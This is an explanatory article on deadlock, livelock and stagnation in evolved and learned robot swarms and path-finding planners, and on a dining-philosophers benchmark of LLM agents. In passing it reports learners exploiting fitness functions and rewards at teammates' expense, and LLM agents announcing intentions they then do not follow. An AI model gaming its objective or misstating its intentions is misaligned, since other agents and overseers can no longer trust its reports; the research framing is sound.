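# Collective failures in learned robot swarms and whether they predict failures among LLM agents

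## Robot swarms, learned controllers and what counts as a collective failure

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local sensing and communication, with no central controller. Researchers borrowed the idea from ants, bird flocks and fish schools, which do things as large groups without any animal directing the rest. The robots are usually cheap, simple and interchangeable. Kuckling (2023), in *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, makes interchangeability part of the definition, so no role may belong to only one robot. In principle, a swarm keeps working when some robots break, and robots can be added or removed without rewriting the software.

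So far this work has mostly happened in laboratories. A typical experiment puts twenty e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 70 millimetres across, into a walled arena of about five square metres. Each robot's software can use readings of nearby obstacles, light, the shade of the floor and neighbours within roughly 70 centimetres. Researchers have assembled swarms of about a thousand smaller robots, but Dorigo, Theraulaz and Trianni (2021), in *Swarm Robotics*, found few published experiments on the scale of a biological swarm. In 2023, Kuckling knew of no real-world application.

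Even in the laboratory, robots in such groups have pushed against each other, blocked each other's way and followed broken members. Companies now run teams of LLM agents, which are large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that act over many steps by using tools or making moves. These teams also fail, and some of their failures resemble those of robot swarms, but the resemblance doesn't establish whether the robot cases could have predicted the LLM failures.

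### Why the group is hard to design

A controller is the program or neural network that turns one robot's sensor readings into actions. An engineer can write only the controller. The desired outcome, such as twenty robots gathered on one spot, is a property of the group, so the engineer can't program it directly.

Group behaviour can be easy to produce from individual rules. In Boids, a classic simulation of flocking, each simulated bird follows three rules: it steers away from neighbours that come too close, moves towards the average position of those nearby and matches their average velocity. A flock forms even though none of the rules refers to one. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) uses Boids as a test case.

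Engineers have to work backwards from the collective behaviour they want to the rules each robot should follow, and no general method exists for this. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, give one reason, which is that nobody knows at design time which robots will meet, or when. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* calls the interactions "virtually impossible to trace" to the behaviour of single robots. The problem is also hard in theory. Bernstein and colleagues, whose proof the review *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* cites, showed that even simple problems of this kind are NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best joint behaviour in polynomial time. Designers therefore settle for controllers that are good enough, and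 run them to find out what else they do.

### Three ways to make a controller

The oldest way to design a swarm robot's controller is to write it by hand, as Maja Matarić did in the 1990s for the behaviours of her "Nerd Herd" robots. This is still the most common approach. A designer writes rules, watches the group, then adjusts the rules and watches again. According to Kuckling, the results are often reasonable, but the work is slow and the outcome depends heavily on the designer.

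Evolutionary robotics replaces that person with a search. A computer designs controllers by repeated selection, recombination and mutation of the best scorers, and the score by which it ranks them is the fitness function. EvoStick, the plainest of the methods that Hasselmann and colleagues compared, shows what one generation involves:

1. The computer starts with 100 neural networks. Each has 25 inputs, nearly all of them sensor readings, and two outputs, the speeds of the left and right wheels. There is nothing in between, so a network amounts to 50 numbers between −5 and 5, random at the outset.
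2. It copies one network into all twenty simulated robots and runs the mission for two or three simulated minutes.
3. It scores the run with the fitness function. Each network gets ten runs per generation, according to Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*.
4. It keeps the 20 best networks unchanged, throws away the other 80, and fills their places with randomly altered copies of the survivors.

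That makes 1,000 simulated runs per generation. Hasselmann and colleagues allowed 200,000 runs for each design, enough for 200 generations.

EvoStick changes controllers only by mutation, while many other methods also use recombination. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe recombination as pairing the genomes (the lists of numbers that define the networks) of two good scorers and mixing them. *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* reports a longer search of this type, with 2,000 generations of 100 groups of four robots, a 0.3 probability of recombination and a 0.05 probability of mutation. In these methods, "population" means the set of competing controllers, not the swarm, whose members usually all run the same controller.

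Fitness functions for swarms tend to be short. In a foraging mission, Hasselmann and colleagues scored the group by K, the number of round trips that the robots made between food and nest in 180 seconds. For a mission in which the robots had to gather on either one of two black patches, the score was

F = Σₜ Σᵢ Iᵢ(t),

where Iᵢ(t) is 1 if robot i is, at time t, on the patch that holds the majority, and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all twenty robots and over the whole mission, so the swarm gains by agreeing early.

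Neither formula prescribes what any robot should do. This is their appeal, because nobody knows how to work that out, but it also causes problems. Three busy foragers and seventeen idle ones score as well as twenty that share the work if both groups collect the same total. Kaiser and Hamann (2024), in *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise*, warn that evolution may raise the score in any way the function permits, including ways the designer would reject. Evolution may also exploit quirks of the simulator, which contributes to the reality gap, the drop in performance when engineers move a simulated design onto real robots.

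The third way is multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which the robots act, receive a numerical reward, and adjust their controllers to earn more of it. The reward serves the same purpose as the fitness function, but it usually has to be given to individual robots during the run, so someone must decide how much each robot contributed to the group's success. Kuckling found no generally applicable method for this, and most researchers divide the credit by hand. Learning is also difficult because each robot's environment includes the other robots, which are changing too.

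*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) shows how easily individual and group reward can diverge. Its simulated foraging robots learn what to do when a collision is imminent. An obvious reward for each robot is P − C, where C is the time it loses to the collision and P is the time it then spends foraging. But a robot can increase this reward by pushing ahead and making its neighbour lose time instead. A corrected reward estimates what the robot adds to the swarm as a whole, and subtracts a further collision penalty that grows with the number of other robots.

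In the same work, Shtossel and Kaminka address the robots' limited memory. A robot that records only whether each of the 24 cells around it is occupied has to distinguish 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible situations, and some popular research robots have two kilobytes of working memory. They therefore give each direction its own small learner and merge the learners' recommendations, which would take 48 states in total for the 24 cells.

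Designers also combine these approaches. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) first train a navigation controller for an individual robot, then use an evolutionary algorithm to tune it for the group. They considered the large transformer models now common elsewhere in robotics but rejected them because such models need too much memory and energy for cheap robots.

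### Failures that no single member shows

A collective failure is a failure of the group that arises from interaction between its members and that testing one member alone cannot reveal. Two robots that each drive well and pass a bench test fail collectively when they meet head-on in a corridor too narrow for both. A dead motor, by contrast, is an individual failure that can be found with a bench test.

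Swarm researchers call desirable collective patterns emergent. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses the term for a pattern that is "not directly encoded in each individual robot" but arises from local interactions and feedback from the surroundings. Collective failures arise the same way, so designers cannot simply remove them without affecting the desirable patterns.

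Two kinds of collective failure, deadlock and livelock, take their names from computing. In a deadlock, no member can progress because each is waiting for another or cancelling out its effort. Robots that push a box from opposite sides with equal force are in deadlock, and so are two programs that each hold a file the other needs. In a livelock, the members keep acting but repeat the same moves without progress, like two people in a hallway who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Unlike a deadlocked group, a livelocked one looks busy, so a monitor that checks only for activity will miss the failure.

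### How teams of LLM agents differ from swarms

The word "swarm" is now also used for LLM software, including OpenAI's Swarm framework, but such software does not necessarily work like a swarm of robots. When Rahman and colleagues used that framework to imitate an ant colony, each LLM agent represented one of the rules, such as the rule for choosing a path, rather than an ant. Even with only three birds, their LLM version of Boids took 1,054 seconds for a job that ordinary code finished in 3.5. By their formula, a small language model with one billion parameters needs about 0.47 gigabytes of memory even after heavy compression, some 2,500 times the working memory of a current e-puck robot.

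LLM agents on a team often share the same pretrained weights, the numbers a developer set by training on vast amounts of text. Robots in a swarm usually run copies of the same network too, but that network was optimized for the task they perform. This difference matters for failure because a habit that a language model acquires in pretraining appears in every copy, whatever the task.

LLM agents can also communicate in natural language. The e-pucks in the experiments of Hasselmann and colleagues could sense a neighbour's presence and rough position, and a better-equipped version could broadcast a single bit. An LLM agent can write "I am editing this file, please wait", which gives it a way to resolve conflicts that the robots lacked, although it can also write this when it isn't true.

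Developers seldom train the members of an LLM team together on the job they will do. This avoids the problems that can come from training on a group score, but it also means the members have had no practice with each other. Many LLM teams also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that hands out subtasks and collects the results, whereas a swarm by definition has none. An orchestrator can detect when agents are blocking each other and decide which goes first, but it is also a single point of failure, which swarm designers set out to avoid.

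### When a robot failure anticipates an LLM failure

With this many differences, surface resemblance is not enough. Two robots stuck in a doorway look like two agents waiting to use the same file, and a writer in need of an analogy can stop there. A robot failure anticipates an LLM failure only if:

- the same cause produces both;
- the same variable makes both better or worse;
- the same remedy works on both.

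In the doorway example, the robots might jam because they run identical controllers and face mirror-image situations, so they make mirror-image moves. The jam then depends on how alike the robots are, and a random delay, different for each robot, should free them. The two LLM agents might instead wait because training has given their model a habit of letting others go first. The two failures look the same from outside, but two different models with the same habit would wait just as long, and a random delay would only postpone the next round of deference. In that case, the robots' jam would not have predicted the agents' failure.

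This standard is hard to meet. Establishing a cause inside a network with billions of weights is difficult, and showing that one variable governs failures in both robots and language models requires matching experiments on each. A parallel may well meet the standard for cause while the question of remedy is unsettled, and the verdict on remedy should then be "open".

Another question serves as a control, which is whether distributed computing, game theory or the study of organisations predicted the same failure without any robots. Often they predicted it early. In 1965, Edsger Dijkstra posed the puzzle now known as the dining philosophers, in which diners who share forks can deadlock. Fred Brooks argued in 1975 that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later.

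Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which groups of ten robots pushed tokens towards a wall. A large token needed at least two robots and earned a point for each of the ten, while a small token needed only one robot and earned a point for that robot alone. A large token was therefore worth ten times as much to the group. When the robots in a group were unrelated, meaning that their genomes were no more alike within groups than between them, they always specialised in small tokens, which were easier to move and earned the pusher the same point. A game theorist could have predicted this from the payoffs, but robot experiments can still measure the effect or test a remedy on learned controllers. The remedy here was to change whether evolution selected controllers for their own score or for their group's.

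Finally, the published failures are a selected sample. Birattari, Ligot and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, distinguish manual and automatic design from semi-automatic design, in which a person inspects the result, adjusts the settings and reruns the search until the result looks right. Failures repaired along the way may never be published, while a spectacular one may become a paper. Some studies keep more complete records. Hasselmann and colleagues ran every method ten times on each of five missions and discarded no robot run, and Ligot and Birattari pooled 1,021 controllers from seven studies, though all were for the e-puck. Experiments on LLM agents are also selective, since researchers often build a situation to provoke the failure they want to study. A published case of either kind proves that a failure can happen under the stated conditions, but not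 how often it happens in ordinary use.

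## Robots that push against each other or block each other's way

In the early 1990s Ronald Kube and Hong Zhang, roboticists at the University of Alberta, built five small robots that pushed a brightly lit box too heavy for one robot to move. Each robot ran two hand-written behaviours, turning towards the light and turning away from obstacles. The robots did not send each other messages. Kube and Bonabeau (1998), in *Cooperative transport by ants and robots*, report that the robots converged on the box and pushed it towards the edge of the test area, in a direction that depended on how many of them happened to be on each side.

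In later simulations, the box sometimes did not move because equal numbers of robots surrounded it and their pushes cancelled out. Kube and Zhang called this stagnation. *Stagnation recovery behaviours for collective robotics* (Kube and Zhang, 1994) lists both stagnation and "cyclic behaviour" as ways that simple reactive robots can stop making progress. The two correspond roughly to deadlock and livelock.

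### Why pushes cancel and no robot can tell

Suppose two robots push towards the centre of a round object, each with force F, and let θ be the angle between their directions. Their combined force is

2F cos(θ/2).

Two robots that each push an object with force F produce a combined force of nearly 2F when they push side by side, and zero when they push from directly opposite sides. The combined force exceeds F only when the angle θ between their pushes is below 120 degrees. Groß and Dorigo (2008) point out in *Evolution of Solitary and Group Transport Behaviors for Autonomous Robots* that two robots at random positions around an object meet this condition about two-thirds of the time. The rest of the time, the pair pushes no harder than one robot would alone.

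A robot caught in such a deadlock has no way to detect it. The robots that Kube and Zhang eventually used had six sensors: two for obstacles, two for the light on the box, one for touch and one for the destination. None measured force. A robot therefore gets the same reading, "touching the box", when a teammate is pushing back from the far side and when it is the first to arrive and the box needs a second pusher. In the second case, it should keep pushing.

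### Stagnation recovery

The remedy came from ants. When prey gets stuck, ants first turn their bodies without letting go, which changes the direction of the pull. If that fails, they let go and take hold somewhere else. Kube and Zhang gave their simulated robots the same two moves and put them on a timer:

1. The robot touches the box at time t and pushes.
2. If it has not moved forward by t + X, it changes its pushing angle by a small random amount (realigning).
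3. If it has still not moved by t + 4X, it leaves and pushes at another point on the box (repositioning).
4. Any movement resets the clock.

The timer runs out whether a robot is stuck or rightly waiting for help, and in both cases the robot wanders off to another side. The rule works because the turns are random. If four robots on the four sides of a box all turned by the same angle at the same moment, their forces would still sum to zero and the box could at most spin. Turns of different sizes leave a net force. This is a simple form of symmetry breaking that needs no communication.

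In the simulations, a run succeeded if the box moved 200 units within 2,000 time steps, and each combination of controller and group size got 25 runs. Recovery made success more likely. Realigning alone worked best in small groups, and repositioning alone did better in large ones. Kube and Bonabeau describe the full rule inconsistently, first placing its reliability between those of the two single moves and then calling it the most successful for large groups. With 25 runs, a success rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the variants is less certain than the finding that recovery helps. Recovery also took time, and in small groups the plain controller was the fastest when it managed to move the box.

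The tests on real robots are harder to interpret. Kube and Bonabeau describe more than 100 trials with one to eleven robots, and 58 recorded successes that took between 32 and 214 seconds. A success rate can't be calculated from these figures because the total mixes different boxes, group sizes and venues. The task had also changed, with a spotlight now marking a destination. A robot in contact with the box pushed only if it could detect the light. Otherwise it moved round the box and tried another spot. Robots on the wrong side therefore stopped opposing the others without waiting for a timeout, and the spotlight was probably the main reason the robots lined up.

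Many later researchers avoided the problem of getting the robots aligned at the start. Tuci, Alkilabi and Akanyeti (2018) reviewed this literature in *Cooperative Object Transport in Multi-Robot Systems* and found that half of the studies of pushing robots started them close to the object and facing the same side of it.

Chen, Gauci and colleagues offered a better solution in *Occlusion-based cooperative transport with a swarm of miniature mobile robots*. Under their hand-written rule, a robot pushes only where the object blocks its view of the goal. All such places are on the far side of the object from the goal, so the robots never take up opposing positions. Chen and colleagues proved that the rule can transport any convex object on a flat surface, and they tested it with 20 e-pucks and three shapes. However, the robots need a goal they can see from anywhere the object doesn't hide it,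 and the proof does not extend to objects with hollows.

### What evolution did about the same problem

Those controllers were all hand-written. Groß and Dorigo used artificial evolution instead. Their simulated robots had a gripper and a camera but could not sense each other. The score depended mainly on how far the object moved in 20 seconds, in any direction. A light three metres away had no effect on the score. In 20 evolutionary runs, a single robot working alone moved a 250-gram object. In another ten, two robots with the same neural network moved a 500-gram object that neither could move alone.

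Groß and Dorigo then copied each network that had evolved in a lone robot into two robots and gave them the heavy object. Average distances fell from between 95 and 138 centimetres to between 30 and 70. Seventeen of the 20 networks made a robot grip the object and drive forward. Two such robots gripped it wherever they reached it and usually failed to push in a common direction, so stagnation also occurred in controllers that were evolved rather than written by hand.

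The other three networks avoided this problem by accident. Their robots pushed backwards with their bodies instead of gripping the object. Once it began to move, the two robots slid along its rim towards each other until they were pushing in the same direction. The networks had never been tested with more than one robot during evolution, so they can't have been selected for this behavior.

The networks that evolved in pairs used the light to choose where to push. Each robot circled the object until it reached a side fixed by the light's direction, often the side opposite the light, and pushed from there. Because both robots ran the same network and sensed the same light, they ended up on the same side. The light had no value in itself, but it served as a convention, roughly like the one Kube and Zhang had deliberately provided with a spotlight.

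The improvement was modest. Pairs that had evolved together moved the heavy object between 42 and 81 centimetres on average, so even the best reached only a little over half of the estimated maximum of 152. The solution was also specialised for two robots. In a test with five robots, the object was five times as heavy as the one a single robot had moved, but no wider. Only about two robots could push it effectively at once, so the networks that did not grip moved it two centimetres or less. Those that gripped the object or each other moved it between 3 and 20. When Groß and Dorigo enlarged the object in proportion, every network could move it again, so crowding had caused this failure. In *Towards group transport by swarms of robots* (Groß and Dorigo, 2009), a network evolved for four robots still worked with 16, though its performance fell from 25 to 10 percent of the theoretical maximum.

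Another solution is to give the robots the information they lack. In *Group Transport of an Object to a Target*, Groß and Dorigo simulated groups in which some robots could not see the destination but could sense traction forces and whether they were moving. An evolved network used these readings to help the blind robots contribute. It clearly outperformed two hand-written policies, one in which the blind robots did nothing and one in which they pulled at full strength.

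The best test on real hardware is in *Design and Analysis of Proximate Mechanisms for Cooperative Transport in Real Robots*, by Alkilabi, Narayan and Tuci. They mounted a small camera under each e-puck, pointing at the floor, to measure how far the robot had actually travelled. They evolved controllers in simulation and tested the best one on groups of three to six real robots. In each of 160 trials, the object was heavy enough to need every robot, and half the group started on each side of it, which made stagnation very likely unless the robots could coordinate. The success rate was close to or well above 80 percent in almost every condition. The main exception was six robots with a short, very heavy object, where some had to push on other robots' round bodies and kept slipping off.

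Alkilabi and colleagues also tested one robot on its own to see what the network had learned. When the object would not move, the robot shifted its point of contact five or six times before going round to the other side. When an experimenter moved the object against the robot, it quickly went round without first trying other points of contact. When the object moved with the robot, the robot kept its position against it. The evolved behavior resembled stagnation recovery, but it improved on the timer by responding differently to a stationary object and to one being pushed the other way.

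### Two identical robots in a corridor

Identical controllers and a shared landmark help robots push a box together, because the robots all have to do the same thing. But when robots meet in a narrow passage, they have to do different things, and identical controllers can cause them to fail.

Researchers study how robots get in each other's way as a problem called multi-agent path finding. Each robot has a starting cell and a goal cell on a grid. At each step it can move one cell or wait, and it must not collide with other robots. A classical planner computes routes for the whole team from a central map. A learned planner gives every robot a copy of the same controller, called a policy in reinforcement learning, which usually relies on what the robot can observe nearby.

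Suppose two robots meet in a corridor one cell wide and seven cells long, with a room at each end. Robot A is travelling right and robot B left, with one empty cell between them. Both follow the rule "if another robot is two cells ahead or nearer, back up one cell; otherwise advance one cell".

| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Distance | Next move of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 3 | cell 5 | 2 | back up |
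| 1 | cell 2 | cell 6 | 4 | advance |
| 2 | cell 3 | cell 5 | 2 | back up |

Step 2 is the same as step 0, so the robots will repeat these moves forever, in a livelock.

Better training would not necessarily prevent this deadlock. Suppose both robots share a deterministic policy π and have the same observation o and the same memory m. Both then take the action π(o, m) and update their memories in the same way, because a deterministic policy always returns the same output for the same input. If the corridor looks the same from either end, their observations match again at the next step, and at every step after that. To get through, one robot has to go while the other gives way, but they always take the same action.

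The argument depends on the two robots' inputs being exactly the same. If a robot's observation is a map with north at the top, an eastbound and a westbound robot have different inputs, and training could in principle produce the convention that eastbound robots go first. But a difference helps only if the policy receives it as input. If the robots in the example met one cell further to the right, they would still oscillate, because their rule uses only distance.

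Identical behaviour does not always cause deadlock. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) mentions a right-hand rule among the earlier remedies for robots that stall short of their goals. Two robots that meet on an open floor can both veer right and pass, but in a corridor one cell wide they have no room to do so.

Randomness breaks the symmetry, but only if the robots stick with the result. Suppose each robot flips a coin to decide whether to go or give way. Half the time the coins differ, and if the robots keep to that outcome, one backs out and the other passes. If they instead flip again at every step, they will usually keep switching between going and giving way without getting past each other. The robot that gives way needs three steps to leave the corridor, and the chance that the same robot gives way three times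 in a row while the other advances is 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 32.

Learned policies can fail by being too undecided as well as by being too predictable. *PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a policy may give similar probabilities to several moves that all look reasonable locally. This hardly matters in open space, but near a bottleneck, repeated sampling produces choices that are inconsistent from one step to the next, and the robots hesitate, block each other or oscillate.

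Daniel Lehmann and Michael Rabin proved the core of this without robots in 1981. They showed that no deterministic program can solve the dining philosophers problem if every diner runs the same program and there is no central control, and they gave a randomised program that does solve it. Developers usually let language models sample their words at random, so two copies seldom match exactly, and the strict symmetry argument will rarely apply to LLM agents. The dithering version from the robot work might apply, and if it does, a fixed order of precedence should help more than extra randomness.

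### How often learned planners get stuck

*PRIMAL* (Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early learned planner, combined reinforcement learning with imitation of a classical planner. Each robot observed the direction and distance of its goal and a 10-by-10 window around itself, and the robots exchanged no messages.

The first difficulty was a different sort of blockage, in which robots trained purely for their own reward drove to their goals as fast as they could and then stayed there, even when they were in another robot's way. The reward explains much of this. A robot lost nothing per step while resting on its goal but lost 0.3 points for each move, so stepping aside and back would lose it about 0.6. Every robot received 20 points when the last one arrived, but training discounted future rewards by 5 percent per step. If the finish was about 70 steps away or more, those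 20 points were worth less than 0.6, and a robot got more reward by continuing to block its teammate.

Sartoretti and colleagues tried sharing rewards among robots within view of each other and saw no noticeable difference. A combination of three other changes worked. They penalized a robot 2 points for resting on its goal while it blocked another or forced a detour of more than ten steps, had the network imitate the classical planner in half of the training episodes, and trained more often in small, cluttered worlds. Leaving out any one of these made the result worse.

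They also dealt with oscillation by forbidding robots during training to return to the cell they had just left. This prevents the two-step loop in the corridor example, but two robots can still stand facing each other, so the ban can turn a livelock into a deadlock.

The results depended heavily on how cramped the world was:

- In a 160-by-160 world without obstacles, PRIMAL succeeded almost every time, even with 1,024 robots.
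- In a medium-sized world with few obstacles, it succeeded more than 60 percent of the time with 512 robots, where the classical planners did poorly.
- In a smaller world full of obstacles, it began to struggle beyond 8 robots, while one of the classical planners coped with up to 64.

Performance also fell as more robots crowded into each one's window. A trial counted as a success only if every robot arrived in time, so one late robot was enough to fail it, and these figures are not deadlock rates. If robots failed independently, a 60 percent success rate with 512 robots would mean that about one in a thousand failed. This estimate is rough because deadlocked robots do not fail independently, but it fits Sartoretti and colleagues' observation that even in failed trials, most robots usually reached their goals quickly and a few did not.

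ORCA, a hand-written method in which each robot adjusts its own speed and direction to avoid collisions, also did very poorly in most worlds with any obstacles and more than 16 robots. This suggests that learning as such did not cause the deadlocks. In both cases, each robot reacts to its surroundings and there is no plan for the group.

Recent work reports the same failures. According to *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2025), deterministic neural policies commonly repeat one sequence of moves without getting closer to the goal, often by shuttling between two cells. He and colleagues built PRIMAL3 largely to deal with bottlenecks, dead ends and persistent conflicts. It is much more capable than its predecessor. It handles up to 100,000 simulated robots, and on maps with randomly placed obstacles it succeeds about as often as the best classical planners.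 For mazes, which are mostly corridors, He and colleagues claim only that it beats other learned planners.

PRIMAL3 owes this only partly to a better network. Its robots also exchange information with those whose routes overlap theirs, and a separate hand-written procedure checks and corrects every move. So the progress since 2018 doesn't show that learned policies no longer get stuck when used on their own. Physical tests have been small by comparison. The original PRIMAL ran on two real robots that shared a factory mock-up with two or three simulated ones.

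### What the remedies cost

The least disruptive remedy is to make robots' speeds differ just before they meet. *LIVEPOINT* (2025) computes a "liveness" value as two robots approach a doorway or an intersection. When the value drops below 0.3, the method changes their speeds so that one goes through first. The paper reports no collisions and a 100 percent success rate in both settings. However, these encounters involved two robots, and slowing one robot does not determine which should back out when several are already stuck in a passage.

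Ranking the robots by priority resolves the standoff. PRIMAL3 corrects moves with a version of priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT). At each step, the robot with the highest priority picks its move first. If a lower-ranked robot is in the way, it inherits the higher priority and has to find somewhere to go, which may displace a third robot, and so on. If the chain reaches a dead end, the procedure backs up and tries another move. In the corridor, A would outrank B, so B would have to retreat.

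PIBT guarantees that no two robots collide in the next step, but He and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee progress. If the procedure starts afresh at every step, it keeps no record of which robots have been waiting, and the same robot can lose every time. Their method therefore bases priority on accumulated waiting time, distance to the goal and a learned component. It also gives PIBT the network's second and third choices, so that a robot denied its first choice does not get an arbitrary substitute. Robots competing for space must then share an up-to-date ranking and settle their moves together, which local sensing alone does not let them do.

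The most drastic remedy is to use a classical planner. Sartoretti and colleagues suggested this in 2018 for the last few robots, when most are already at their goals and the remaining problem is easy. Later systems use a planner mid-run. *PC2P* (2026) identifies a group of neighbouring robots that cannot move, draws the smallest map that contains them, sets temporary goals for those whose real goals lie outside it, and uses an expert planner to separate them. The graph-attention system checks whether a robot has returned to the same cell within a few steps, typically fewer than three. If so, it replaces the network's choice with a default preference that is not learned. Because the check covers so few steps, it catches a robot shuttling between two cells but would miss a longer loop.

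Every such fallback gives up some of the advantages of learned planners. Someone has to collect the positions and goals of all the robots the classical planner plans for, and the planner can also be slow. Sartoretti and colleagues allowed their classical planners between one and five minutes per problem, while PRIMAL needed less than a tenth of a second per robot per step. Classical planners have become much faster since then, but they may still have to plan again when a robot slips or stalls.

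*LLMDR* (2025) uses a large language model to detect deadlocks. The model receives a log of the robots' recent actions and has to identify those that are standing still or wandering, without mistaking a robot that has arrived for one that is stuck. It groups stuck robots that are within two cells of each other and chooses one of two strategies, which PIBT then carries out. The model is outside the team and works from a record of every robot's moves, which none of the robots in the corridor had.

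## LLM agents that block each other over shared resources

The robots in the corridor get stuck because they are identical and move at the same moment. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) puts LLM agents in a similar position by using copies of one language model as the philosophers in Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem.

### Five philosophers and five forks

Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. It sees only its own state and whether each of its two forks is free, and it can't take a fork that a neighbour is holding. After eating, it automatically releases both forks and is hungry again.

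In simultaneous play, all five philosophers choose at once from the same snapshot of the table. If they all grab their left forks, every grab succeeds, but each philosopher's right fork is then in a neighbour's hand, and nobody can eat until someone lets go. In sequential play, the philosophers choose one at a time and see the results of earlier moves, so a philosopher can notice that a fork is gone and hold back. If all five still grab left, they reach the same deadlock.

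Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran five models and, for comparison, players that chose their actions at random. The prompt named the puzzle and told the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group and share them fairly. These are the shares of episodes that ended in deadlock with five agents and no messages, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Player | Episodes per mode | Simultaneous | Sequential |
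|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random play | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

In simultaneous play, four of the five models jammed more often than random players did. The fifth, GPT-5.2, may have too, but its interval overlaps with the random players' interval.

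A transcript from a smaller table suggests why. With three GPT-5.2 agents, the deadlock rate was 95 percent. In one of these games, all three agents found both forks free and grabbed the right one, each citing the value of a consistent order. The standard solution to the puzzle does use a consistent order, but the order is of forks, which are numbered, and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered of its two first. For one philosopher, that fork is on the opposite side from everyone else's, so they can't all reach the same way. The agents instead applied the idea to their hands, and they deadlock when they all take the right fork first.

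### What the deadlock rate counts

The benchmark ends an episode as soon as every philosopher is hungry and holds exactly one fork, so the agents can't use their release action to break the deadlock. This matters most for random play. Each random player would release on the next step with probability 1/4, so the chance that at least one of the five would do so is 1 − (3/4)⁵, or 76 percent. Most of the deadlocks behind the 13 percent figure would have cleared almost at once. The benchmark therefore measures how often agents reach a deadlock, but not whether they would have got out of it. Kube and Zhang's robots, which tried something else when they noticed a lack of progress, would have failed under the same rule.

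Claude's 60 percent in sequential play has a different cause. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 36 percent of its actions waiting, against 11 percent for Gemini. In the episodes that ran out of time, the agents alternated between waiting and grabs that achieved nothing, and no agent ever held two forks or put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these timeouts as deadlocks, so a slow table can get the same score as a stuck one. Grok showed a milder version of this pattern, which they attribute to a habit of waiting by default. They suspect that more random sampling or a prompt against waiting would help, but they tested neither.

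### What freed Gemini

The most useful part of the benchmark is a set of variations on the simultaneous game, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did worst. Each row changes the game in one respect, except the memory row, which pools two settings.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One message with each action | 30 | 87% | 0.14 |
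| Three rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt: fixed grab order | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Prompt: sometimes wait before grabbing | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt: predict your neighbours first | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Memory of the last three or five steps | 20 each | 85–90% | 0.15–0.27 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

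A result of zero in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent, but the drop from 90 percent is still far too large to be due to chance.

The benchmark's one-round and three-round versions differ in the timing of messages as well as in the number of rounds. In the one-round version, an agent writes its message and chooses its action in the same reply, so its neighbours read "I will grab left" after it has already grabbed. The agents also often did something other than what they had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its stated intentions only 29 percent of the time, and its deadlock rate rose from 25 to 65 percent when it could send messages. In the three-round version, the agents finish talking before anyone moves. The benchmark has no version with a single round of talk before acting, so it doesn't show that several rounds are necessary. Three rounds also take four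 to five times as many model calls.

The grab-order prompt adds no overhead and produced the most meals of any five-agent version. Under it, even-numbered philosophers reach for their right fork first and odd-numbered ones for their left. At least one pair of neighbours then reaches for the same fork. One gets it, and the other waits empty-handed, which leaves its second fork free for the neighbour on its other side. This is a form of resource ordering, which computer scientists have used since Dijkstra's work on the problem.

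The other two prompts are weaker evidence about the mechanism because both include part of the answer. The waiting prompt states that deadlock occurs if all agents grab at the same time, and the prediction prompt suggests waiting when that seems likely.

Ten agents do better because a ring of any size can jam in only two ways, with everybody holding a left fork or everybody holding a right fork. One philosopher who acts differently is enough to prevent a jam, and a larger table is more likely to have one. For random players, the chance that all grab the fork on the same side in the first step is 2 × (1/4)ᴺ, which is 1 in 32 for three players, 1 in 512 for five and 1 in 524,288 for ten. Their measured deadlock rates over whole episodes were about 60, 13 and 0 percent.

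The same arithmetic can roughly account for Gemini's results. Suppose a table has 30 chances to jam, and each agent independently makes the popular move with probability 0.6 each time. Five agents would then jam in 91 percent of episodes and ten agents in 17 percent. So the ten agents need not have coordinated any better than the five.

### Newer models at the same table

The makers of all five models have since replaced them. The closest thing to a replication is *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026). In this version, the five philosophers always took turns, in an order shuffled each round, and could see who held their forks. Over 30 episodes per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, deadlocked in 87 percent.

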